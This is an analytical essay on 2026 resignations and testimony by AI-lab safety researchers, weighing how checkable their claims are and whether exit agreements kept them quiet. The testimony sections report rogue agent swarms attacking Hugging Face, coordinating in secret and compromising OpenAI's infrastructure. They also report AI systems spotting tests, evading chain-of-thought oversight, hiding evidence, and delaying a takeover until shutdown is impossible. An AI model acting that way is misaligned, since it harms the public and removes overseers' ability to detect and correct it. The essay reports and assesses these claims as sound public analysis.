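He used little of this freedom. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) noted that he had first told the story of the 25 pages in July. The table compares the essay with what reporters quoted from his testimony.

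| Subject | July essay | October testimony |
|---|---|---|
| The two policy executives | Unnamed | Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter |
| Their handling of the proposal | They stopped answering him after their staff had looked at it | They "never finished evaluating it" |
| His view of Hassabis | He used to think of him as a thoughtful man in a demanding company | He "felt ashamed of Demis and of working at Google" |
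| Chance of an AI takeover | No figure | "Roughly one in three" |
| Hassabis's plan for an oversight body funded by the industry | Not discussed | Criticized |

The only new details that can be checked are the names of Hassabis and Dean. Reporters now know whom to ask, but Turner probably didn't need a subpoena to name them. Both men hold senior posts, and his essay had already described what they did. In it he argued that it was fair to discuss people who had made public promises and then stayed silent. Hassabis and Dean had both signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which may be why he named them and not the policy staff. The list may also be incomplete, because reporters quoted only a few of Turner's sentences from a hearing that, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers.

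*“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, 高's Chinese report on the hearing, also includes the witness's description of how a takeover might happen. He said a group of superintelligent systems would expect people to resist, so it would wait to act until nobody could shut it down. Turner had made much the same argument in an appendix to the essay, warning that the military might run Google's model without anyone trained to check its reasoning for deception.

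Turner repeated the figure of one in three at a summit in New Delhi on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reports that he gave it as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years and urged companies to slow their largest training runs. An AI takeover need not kill everyone, so he either gave two different estimates that happened to match or used the terms loosely. Either way, the number is an opinion, and an outsider can learn nothing about Google from it.

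### Google's position

Google seems not to have publicly disputed the dates, names or messages in Turner's account, but it has defended the policy. In February 2025, Hassabis co-authored a post announcing new AI principles without Google's earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". In his view, Google still weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and democracies need AI companies to work with their governments.

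Turner replies that a company which decides case by case has no principle to break. He adds that Google can't weigh harms it will never hear about, because the military won't report how it uses the model on classified missions. Managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through an interface, not the model itself. Turner guesses that the interface runs on servers inside the military's network, where Google couldn't see the requests.

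Some of the evidence in his essay favours Google. He reports that the company apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its process sometimes blocks a project. He also includes Google's response about the cloud sales, which is that immigration agencies use the same commercial services as any other customer.

Chen reported in Gothamist that Google's witness at the Council was Alice Friend, a policy director. Izaguirre (2026) wrote in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the companies' panel described how AI already improves people's lives and stressed the companies' focus on safety. These accounts don't establish whether Google's executives read Turner's proposal before they signed.

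### Robinson on OpenAI's culture

Two days before Turner testified, David Robinson announced in an Atlantic essay that he had left OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 major product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

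Press accounts of Robinson's essay contain few inside facts. He wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If so, most of OpenAI's staff arrived after the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success. Steven Adler similarly recalled that hardly anyone at a safety off-site had worked at OpenAI before it had a commercial business. This doesn't necessarily mean that people were leaving in protest, because rapid hiring would also make most of the staff recent arrivals.

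Robinson also wrote that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He was drawing on direct experience, and William Saunders gave a similar account in 2024, when he testified that the company set release dates before deciding on the safety work. But an outsider would want to know which of the 12 launches Robinson meant, how long his team had for each and whether anyone refused a request for more time. None of the coverage mentions such a refusal. His most specific example, the July attack on Hugging Face, was already public.

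The rest of Robinson's statement is an argument about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals. If a company waits for failures of that size before adding safeguards, it will add them too late.

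He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where safeguards keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that a lab should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releasing a model. He thought new laws would not be enough without a new science of controlling autonomous agents.

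Miles Brundage had defended the same method in 2025, in his dispute with OpenAI over GPT-2. He and Robinson may not disagree much, since mistakes with GPT-2 could do little damage and Robinson's complaint is that this is no longer true. The comparison with nuclear power is weak in one respect, because engineers know which safeguards a reactor needs partly from studying past accidents, and labs have much less to study. Robinson concedes, in calling for a new science, that a lab that stopped learning from its releases would need some other way to find out how its agents fail.

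OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, though it could have cited specific decisions. The News International noted that the company had just cancelled a model because of problems found in safety testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. Those decisions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI launches whatever it has built. But they came after the Hugging Face attack, so they also fit Robinson's description of a company that tightens its safeguards after something has gone wrong.

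The essay appeared within days of the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no connection between the two. On 10 October Robinson repeated to NPR's Scott Simon that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, as summarized in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. No new incident from the interview seems to have reached the wider press, though a week is a short time for new details to emerge.

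### The agreements they had signed

None of the four seems to have said publicly what agreements bound them when they left. Sharma, Hitzig and Robinson probably had no non-disparagement clause, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved to drop it from their standard exit agreements in 2024. Turner's position is less clear, because the reports of such clauses at DeepMind concern its London staff and he worked in California. Even if he had signed one, he might have felt free to criticize Google because it says it doesn't enforce the clause against former employees. All four almost certainly had confidentiality agreements, which would have restricted them in different ways. Hitzig could argue from a product decision that OpenAI had announced, and Turner could rely on his own letters and the replies he did or didn't get. Robinson's most valuable knowledge was probably about what happened between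 a model's first safety test and the published report, which OpenAI would have good reason to treat as confidential. Sharma's team worked on preventing misuse of Anthropic's models, and a frank account of where its defences had failed could have helped people misuse them.

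## Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo before lawmakers, autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about a month before Robinson's essay, and announced it that evening in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Outsiders could check very little in the thread, but it reached far more people than any earlier resignation statement. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the first post at 169 million views after five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's in 2024. Within a month Coxon had given several interviews and testified to the New York City Council. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had announced his departure from OpenAI in a single line, testified at the same hearing, five days after appearing before the US Senate.

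### Coxon's thread and his colleagues' replies

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", and that "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said they were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

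Apart from the resignation itself, the only checkable details in Coxon's thread are his three years in the industry and his field of research, neither of which concerns how the companies behaved. His most striking claim, in a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026), was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". He had heard this himself, but he named nobody, so a reporter would not have known whom to ask.

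Some of Coxon's colleagues then spoke up on their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend. paddo noted that two other Anthropic researchers called the thread "broadly accurate". Coxon had not named anyone when he made his claim, but three named employees backed it within about two days.

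Their support doesn't cover everything he wrote. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and Coxon's ends around 2030, so a 10% risk over ten years could mean a much smaller one over the first four. The replies are also evidence only of what staff believe, which may be wrong. Gary Marcus, who had interviewed Saunders in 2024, made a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that Coxon could describe what many people at the two companies think, but considered some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise.

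### How the interviews narrowed the accusation

The thread may not contain Coxon's earliest public words, because the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread went up, according to paddo. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he told the Journal that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the labs, and that events could slip out of human control by the end of 2027. He also thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. The forecast is his opinion, but any colleague could confirm or deny that people in the labs use those phrases.

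Coxon then gave more interviews, including one with Anderson Cooper on CNN and one with WIRED, which *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reported. The most informative was with Axios on 9 September, the day after he resigned. In it, he said he had worked at Anthropic for just four months and had left before any of his equity vested. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

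The thread was easy to misread about his length of service. "Three years" at "both" companies was accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that he had known Anthropic for years. Fortune's headline writer apparently read it that way, since the magazine ran an Associated Press story, Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), under a headline about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab".

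Other people understated his time at Anthropic. According to paddo, some critics said six weeks. Paddo's own article says four months but also gives a July starting date, which would make it about two months. Marcus suspected that false figures had come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. If Coxon's own figure is right, he joined Anthropic around May, after more than two years at OpenAI. He therefore had much less experience of Anthropic, the company he resigned from, than of OpenAI, which he also accused.

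Coxon's remark about safety narrowed the accusation further. He told Axios that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is a prediction about how competition affects companies, and making it requires no inside knowledge. Someone who had read only that Anthropic was not "acting responsibly" would probably have assumed that Coxon had seen it cut corners.

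He hadn't contradicted himself. In the thread he had called the race itself irresponsible, and a company can join a reckless race while following all its own safety rules. As Stanciuc had already pointed out, he had called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This criticism of Anthropic is more pointed than anything in the thread, although it describes a mood rather than an event.

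Coxon's remark doesn't clear Anthropic either. A pretraining researcher with four months there might not have seen how managers decided whether a model was safe to release. He was also speaking only about Anthropic, and Axios reported no similar assurance about OpenAI. Still, he had just told millions of people that the company was gambling with their lives, and his admission is more believable because it weakened that case.

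### Anthropic's response and Coxon's agreements

Anthropic first responded with a general statement to CBS, reported by paddo, that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a CNN interview on 13 September, saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, dealt with some of the same dangers. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

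In paddo's view, Amodei's answer shows that the two men never disagreed about the facts. They probably didn't, but the thread contained hardly any facts to dispute. A chief executive can agree that the whole industry is racing without admitting that his own company did anything wrong. Amodei would have found it much harder to agree if Coxon had described a specific safety test that Anthropic skipped.

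Coxon does not seem to have said publicly what he signed when he left either company. Like Sharma and Hitzig, he probably had no non-disparagement clause. He almost certainly had a confidentiality agreement with each company, which could explain why he described the mood inside the labs freely but said little about their models and projects.

Anthropic also had little financial leverage over Coxon. He told Axios that employees have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. He therefore gave up pay he had not yet earned, though Axios's headline said he "gave up his equity". Kokotajlo, by contrast, had been ready to lose equity he already owned.

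Coxon brought up the equity to answer the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to make AI companies look powerful and therefore valuable. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This is a good answer for Anthropic, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, so anyone who believes that frightening the public raises AI companies' valuations could say he still stands to gain. The simpler view is that an OpenAI shareholder takes a financial risk by publicly calling the company irresponsible.

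### Kokotajlo at the Senate

On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Senator Hawley. He submitted a written statement and gave a five-minute talk, the text of which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He discussed his resignation in only one sentence of the talk, saying he had left OpenAI "partly due to losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly", and partly to speak more freely about the industry and where it was heading.

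The first half of that sentence repeats his April 2024 line almost word for word and, at least in this summary, adds no event or date to explain how he lost confidence. The second half is new. When he left, he wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, which doesn't sound like someone who resigned in order to speak. He may have remembered his motives differently by 2026, when speaking about AI had become his profession as head of the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. But he had refused OpenAI's exit agreement at great expected cost, which is consistent with wanting to stay free to talk.

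The rest of the talk is far more detailed, and much of it is about OpenAI. But Kokotajlo left two years before most of the events he described, so he could not have witnessed them.

| Detail in the talk | Basis |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the future of AI was part of his job at OpenAI | His own experience |
| About a thousand AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Public reports |
| Other groups of agents went rogue too, and at least one seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure | Public reports |
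| OpenAI let the evaluator METR investigate one incident, with six days on its premises | Public reports |
| Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, barely looks at raw code anymore | Selsam's published statement |
| OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their computing power on AI research and development | Outside estimates |
| AI has about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 | His own forecast |

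Kokotajlo's account went from no checkable details in April 2024 to at least six, not counting the forecast. Yet only one of them, his old job, comes from his own time at the company. The public had learned more about OpenAI as he knew it from his 2024 interviews, in which he described urging Sam Altman to spend more on safety. He now mostly interprets evidence that other people have gathered, as an expert witness does in court.

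He used these details to make an argument about the whole industry. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate AI research and would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would supervise them roughly as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on the AIs' own explanations. If the agents pursued goals of their own, he said, people might not find out in time.

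He gave three reasons why such problems will become harder to notice. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but he believes this is coming to an end. As the systems become better at hacking, they may also become able to hide the evidence of what they have done.

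The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. According to Kokotajlo, the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks. They had also apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests, so those scores gave little warning. The attack is weaker evidence for his larger fear, that a future group of agents could hide its actions completely, because OpenAI eventually discovered the attack and outsiders learned enough about it for him to describe it to senators.

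His two recommendations were also about the industry. He wanted far more openness about what happens inside the labs, and compared METR's visit to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted labs to use less of their computing power to automate research. Cutting that share from about half to 10%, for example, would slow the race and leave more computing power for safety work and serving customers.

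Kokotajlo's testimony makes a more specific argument about the industry than his resignation statements did, but it adds little detail about OpenAI. His reason for leaving in 2024 was, in effect, a prediction that OpenAI would not behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Others can now test that prediction against the incidents of 2026, but those incidents don't show what he saw at OpenAI before April 2024 that made him lose confidence.

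### The City Council hearing

On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing as it considered ten bills on AI. It was the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part. Coxon attended voluntarily and in person. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena, Stan reported. The Council also heard about Turner's campaign against Google's Pentagon deal. SpaceXAI was subpoenaed too but did not attend, and Speaker Julie Menin planned to go to court over its absence.

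The press quoted only a small part of what the witnesses said. BetaNYC has published a full transcript of 830 speaking turns, with a link to the video, which it advises readers to check before quoting. The press probably favoured alarming predictions over dull facts about how the labs work, so the witnesses may have given more checkable details than the coverage suggests.

Coxon told the Council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. In his September thread, he had reported what other people in the industry thought could happen. His own estimate is a stronger claim, but it is no easier to check.

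Two of Coxon's other remarks were more specific. Gioino reports that Coxon described his work at the end of his time at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, and that he thought AI was nearly capable of it. This is a first-hand account that Anthropic could confirm or deny. It also gives some substance to the thread's reference to "self-improving" AI, since an AI that can do a pretraining researcher's job can help build its own successor. In the published quotations, Coxon didn't say which parts of the job he had handed over or how well the AI did them.

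Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." He would have seen how his own colleagues worked, but he could only have inferred what happened across two large companies. Selsam's statement, which Kokotajlo had quoted to the Senate, supports the claim because Selsam was describing his own habits at OpenAI. It also means the claim was not entirely new. To test the claim properly, an outsider would need the companies' records of who reviewed which changes and how many errors got through.

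The remark about code is hard to reconcile with what he had told Axios four weeks earlier, when he said that pressure might lead to skipping "steps in the oversight process." Reading code carefully looks like one of those steps. Perhaps he was thinking mainly of OpenAI when he spoke to the Council, or he saw checking code as ordinary engineering rather than a safety measure. He may also have meant in September only that he had never seen managers knowingly trade safety for speed.

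| What Coxon added | When | Effect on his accusation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the labs talk of "crunch time" and "endgame" | 8 September | Supports it |
| He spent only four months at Anthropic | 9 September | Narrows it |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast rivals | 9 September | Narrows it |
| He had no vested Anthropic equity but still held OpenAI equity | 9 September | Bears on his motives only |
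| He worked on automating his own job | 5 October | Supports it |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code carefully | 5 October | Supports it, if true of both companies |

The two details that narrow the accusation came from a press interview, and the two from the hearing made it stronger. A journalist has reason to ask a critic how long he worked somewhere and what he saw, while a witness who wants new laws will naturally choose facts that show why they are needed. Coxon had no subpoena to release him from his confidentiality agreements when he spoke to the Council, and no restraint on him is known to have ended between September and October.

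The Council subpoenaed Kokotajlo, but nothing suggests that the Senate did, so his two appearances allow a rough comparison of testimony with and without a subpoena. He said much the same at both. At each hearing he compared the study of AI alignment to psychology rather than engineering, and warned that safety fixes might turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". He also told the Council that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had coordinated in secret and that "It took days for OpenAI to find out". These events, again, happened long after he had left the company.

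The Council's subpoena left Kokotajlo free to answer questions about OpenAI before April 2024. None of the press reports mentions such a question.

The companies' representatives were less forthcoming than the researchers. Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk of AI, and none gave a figure. Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, replied "I don't know", and said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Izaguirre reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Press headlines were also critical. Clark (2026) quoted Dwyer in *'I don't know'*, and McDonough (2026) used the headline *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*.

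The criticism is a little unfair to Dwyer. Nobody knows how to measure this risk, and the figures that Coxon and Turner gave were personal estimates. Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. That was more useful than a percentage, because the Council could have asked to see the case for the models OpenAI was training at the time and checked it in a way that nobody can check a probability.

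New York City Public Advocate Jumaane Williams also asked the companies which single safeguard they would resist most, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The companies' representatives said they were open to some of the Council's proposals. But the coverage includes no reply from them to Coxon's claim about unchecked code, although Logan Graham, who represented Anthropic and leads its Frontier Red Team, should have been able to say whether it was true there.

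## Which explanations fit the order of events

Six days after OpenAI released former staff from its non-disparagement clause, Fortune (2024) called the clause "a key motivating factor" behind their silence. If that is right, former staff should have given more specific accounts soon after they were free to criticize the company, and those who were always free to do so shouldn't have needed to wait.

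In the table below, a detail counts as substantial if it concerns something the company did, comes from the speaker's own knowledge and was new to the public. Details about the exit papers don't count. Joint filings such as the April 2025 amicus brief don't count either, because a reader can't tell which signatory knew what. "Probably not" marks people who left OpenAI or Anthropic after the company dropped the clause from its standard papers but haven't publicly described their own papers.

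| Person | First statement | Bound by a non-disparagement clause | Released | First substantial checkable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner (a director) | November 2023 | Apparently not | Not applicable | 28 May 2024, podcast |
| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | No, refused to sign | Not applicable | 4 June 2024, press interview |
| Saunders | Early May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown (23 May 2024 if he had signed) | Late August 2024, essay |
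| Sutskever | 14 May 2024 | Yes, according to Piper | No release known | 1 October 2025, deposition |
| Leike | 15 May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 17 May 2024, thread on X |
| Barnes | Unknown | Yes | May 2024 | None found |
| Hilton | Unknown | Yes | Apparently May 2024 | April 2026, press interview |
| Aschenbrenner | 4 June 2024 | No, refused to sign | Not applicable | Same day, podcast |
| Murati | September 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 6 May 2026, recorded testimony |
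| Brundage | October 2024 | Probably not | Not applicable | Same day, essay |
| Campbell | November 2024 | Probably not | Not applicable | 7 May 2026, trial |
| Adler | January 2025 | Probably not | Not applicable | May 2025, podcast |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Probably not | Not applicable | None found |
| Hitzig | February 2026 | Probably not | Not applicable | None found |
| Turner | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Same day, essay |
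| Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Probably not | Not applicable | 5 October 2026, city hearing |
| Robinson | 3 October 2026 | Probably not | Not applicable | None found |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | 8 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Same day, posts on X |

The third column is the weakest. Only Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Barnes and Hilton have made their own position clear. In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed to remedy this by having everyone free of the non-disparagement clause say so, which would make the silence of the rest more conspicuous. By then, seven people on a list of more than 500 possible signatories had done so.

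### Three predictions

If the clause made first statements vague, people who never accepted it should have been specific at once. Aschenbrenner was, but Kokotajlo gave up his equity rather than accept the clause and then published a single line. Toner, who seems never to have had such a clause, waited six months. Gretchen Krueger wasn't subject to it either, and her criticism in May 2024, as The Decoder quoted it, listed things OpenAI should improve, such as documentation and policy enforcement, without describing any specific failure.

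Leike's case is hard to classify unless he says whether he signed OpenAI's exit agreement. The Daily Dot recorded that he posted "I resigned" on the night of Wednesday 15 May. By noon on Friday, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) had reported his criticisms, six days before OpenAI released anyone from the agreement. If he had signed, the agreement didn't stop him from speaking. He probably hadn't, since Thursday was his last day and OpenAI's letter gave leavers 60 days to sign. In that case he was free to speak and gave specific criticisms within two days, roughly as the theory predicts.

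The theory also predicts that people will become specific soon after a release. Barnes and Hilton are the best test because both say they had signed, but neither fits the prediction. After her release, Barnes explained what else keeps researchers quiet. Hilton had left on good terms and, by The Decoder's account, without intending to criticize OpenAI. His remark about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India came two years after his release, in an article by two New Yorker reporters.

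Saunders fits the theory better, if he signed something on leaving. A reader of his May post asked him to "confirm or deny" that he had, and he seems not to have replied. He criticized OpenAI in general terms within about two weeks of the release and in detail after three months. Sutskever, whom OpenAI apparently never released, stayed silent until lawyers questioned him. His silence fits the theory, though he may simply not have wanted to talk.

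The 23 May letters may have released hundreds of people from the clause at once. If the clause had been suppressing many specific stories, some should have come out that summer, but very few did. Most of those people probably had no grievance, and others may have spoken to reporters off the record, so the lack of stories is only moderate evidence against the theory.

The clause did suppress discussion of one subject, the clause itself. Before Vox published the terms, a commenter called gwern correctly inferred from the "conspicuous and repeated silence" of former staff that a secret exit agreement existed. The inference worked because so many people declined to answer the same question. One person's bland farewell is much weaker evidence of such an agreement, since it could have many other causes.

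The last prediction is that people who left after the companies dropped the clause would be specific from the start, but most weren't. Of the eight who resigned from OpenAI or Anthropic after that point, only Brundage included a new fact about the company's conduct in his first statement. Seven people in the table left OpenAI under the old terms, and five of them have a dated first statement. Of those five, only Aschenbrenner included such a fact, if "I resigned" counts as Leike's first statement. The share was therefore no higher among those who left later. Leaving out Murati, who may have negotiated a mutual clause, changes little.

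If the theory allows a delay of a few months instead of requiring "at once", it no longer distinguishes people who had the clause from people who didn't. The looser version may be reasonable, because even a free person may need a few months to find a lawyer or a journalist, and it fits both Kokotajlo and Saunders. But it also fits Adler, who became specific about four months after his first posts and probably never had a clause to be released from.

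Dismissal predicts a specific first statement much better than the contract does. All four people in the table whom OpenAI fired gave specific first statements, compared with two of the 13 who resigned and whose first statement has a known date. Korbak, Wang and Balesni spoke together about the same events, so the four are closer to two independent cases. The link still makes sense because a person answering an accusation has to say what happened.

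### What happened when three states narrowed such agreements

Twenty people are too few to reveal a modest effect. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) looked for one in much larger data by studying three American state laws that stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect on 1 January 2019 and also covered agreements that workers had already signed. New Jersey's (March 2019) and Illinois's (January 2020) covered only new contracts.

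Sockin and colleagues measured the result in reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars and describe the pros and cons. They couldn't see whether a particular reviewer had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they used survey answers from 33,000 workers to estimate how common these agreements were in each of 15 industries. The estimates ranged from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. They counted non-disparagement terms as part of non-disclosure agreements because contracts often combine the two.

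A plain comparison of California before and after 2019 would mislead, because these states also passed other measures against harassment at about the same time. The researchers therefore used a method called triple differences. In simplified form:

Effect = (change in ratings where agreements are common − change where they are rare) in the three states − the same difference in all other states

The subtraction inside the brackets removes anything that affected every industry in a state equally, such as new harassment training. Subtracting the other states' figure removes national trends in particular industries. The actual calculation used each industry's exact share of covered workers and compared reviews of the same firm in the same state.

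Across 3.65 million reviews, the estimated change in rating was −0.270 stars in an industry where every worker has an agreement, relative to one where nobody does. About 60% of workers have one, so the average effect was a fall of 0.270 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, which is nearly 5% of the average rating of 3.48. The other effects can be scaled in the same way.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change |
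|---|---|---|
| One-star reviews | 14.3% of reviews | Up 2.3 percentage points |
| Five-star reviews | 32.3% of reviews | Down 4.7 points |
| Reviews with words linked to harassment | 1.9% of reviews | Up 0.4 points |
| Critical reviewers who hid their job title | 16.0% of critical reviews | Down 3.6 points |

Reviewers also wrote more about the cons but no more about the pros. Sockin and colleagues give the increase as 7.8%, though scaling it like the other figures would make it nearer 5%. They list the final version of the study as published in PNAS in 2026. The Upjohn Institute, which employs one of the three researchers, reports in *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) that ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

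Silence agreements do therefore silence people, but the effect on an average worker is small, about two extra one-star reviews in every hundred. Nobody could detect an effect that small among twenty former researchers. OpenAI's clause may have had a much larger effect on each person, since it put at risk vested equity that was sometimes worth millions. The failed predictions are therefore evidence against the clause being the main cause of vague first statements, though it may still have been a smaller one.

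The numbers should not be applied directly to safety researchers. The state laws protected only statements about unlawful conduct, and most of what safety researchers complain about is legal. California's law had been in force for five years when Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, but it would not have helped someone who only thought a launch was rushed. The abstract of Sockin and colleagues' later working paper states that the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the team can't tell how much of the effect came from the contracts and how much from that protection.

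Publicity also contributed. News coverage of silence agreements peaked in the year before each law took effect, and the researchers attribute 20–30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to that coverage. At OpenAI, the publicity and the release came within the same week, so anyone who spoke up in June 2024 might have been responding to either.

They also measured a different outcome, star ratings, which are opinions. Someone who lowers a rating from three stars to one has become more critical without giving an outsider anything to check. Saunders did something close to this in June 2024, months before his essay.

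A study of news coverage is closer to these cases. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements about misconduct, the affected companies received more press coverage, and its tone was more negative. Most of the increase was in articles about legal issues and social responsibility. It was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier labs certainly have high media visibility.

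Other research makes it less likely that the workplaces had become worse. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety and other working conditions improved after such laws. *Building Human Capital* cites 2025 work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that federal safety inspections started by whistleblowers increased substantially after the laws. Workers were apparently taking specific complaints to a regulator, where journalists wouldn't see them.

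### Whistleblower laws

The dates rule out most of the new laws as an explanation. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after Toner, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage, Adler and Sutskever had all given their first substantial details. The federal bill never passed. In his written testimony of September 2024, Saunders described security holes at OpenAI while still asking senators for "legal protections for whistleblowing employees".

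Whistleblower protection doesn't easily explain the 2026 accounts because of who received them. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but Turner published an essay, Coxon used X and the press, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted publicly after OpenAI had fired them. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies came closest to a protected report, but the law doesn't mention former employees. The EU's rules can protect publication, but nobody in the table is known to have relied on them.

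These laws could still have changed what people report in private. A large number of reports in the California attorney general's yearly summaries would show that staff are using the law, even if newspapers don't cover any of the reports.

### Rival explanations

Nine people in the table gave specifics only after their first dated statement. Seven of them, all but Leike and Saunders, did so in an interview, deposition, trial or hearing. This pattern holds whether or not the person ever had a non-disparagement clause, and it makes direct questioning the most promising rival explanation.

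Hearings can test whether questioning led witnesses to disclose new details, because a witness reads a prepared text and then answers questions on the same day, under the same contracts. In 2024 Saunders described the security holes in his prepared text, then made the point about "research velocity" in response to senators' questions. The New York transcript would allow the same comparison for Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner. If new details appear mainly in the answers, the questions prompted them, but if they are mostly in the prepared statements, the witnesses had already decided to disclose them.

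Longer accounts did not always disclose more. Hitzig and Robinson each had a full newspaper or magazine essay and used it mostly for argument, whereas Leike disclosed the shortage of compute in a short thread. Saunders's Senate statement was several times longer than his May post but contained no more checkable details. Because interviews are long, the effect of length is easy to confuse with the effect of being questioned.

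Confidentiality agreements stayed in force throughout, so they can't by themselves explain why people said more later. They can explain what people still haven't said, such as which launches Robinson thought OpenAI had rushed. A subpoena lifts the restriction for the questions a witness has to answer. Kokotajlo and Turner both testified in New York under subpoena, as Stan reported, and neither is known to have disclosed anything technical. If someone had asked them for technical details, that would be good evidence that they had nothing more to tell. A lawmaker could find out whether a subpoenaed witness has more to tell by asking about a specific unpublished safety test.

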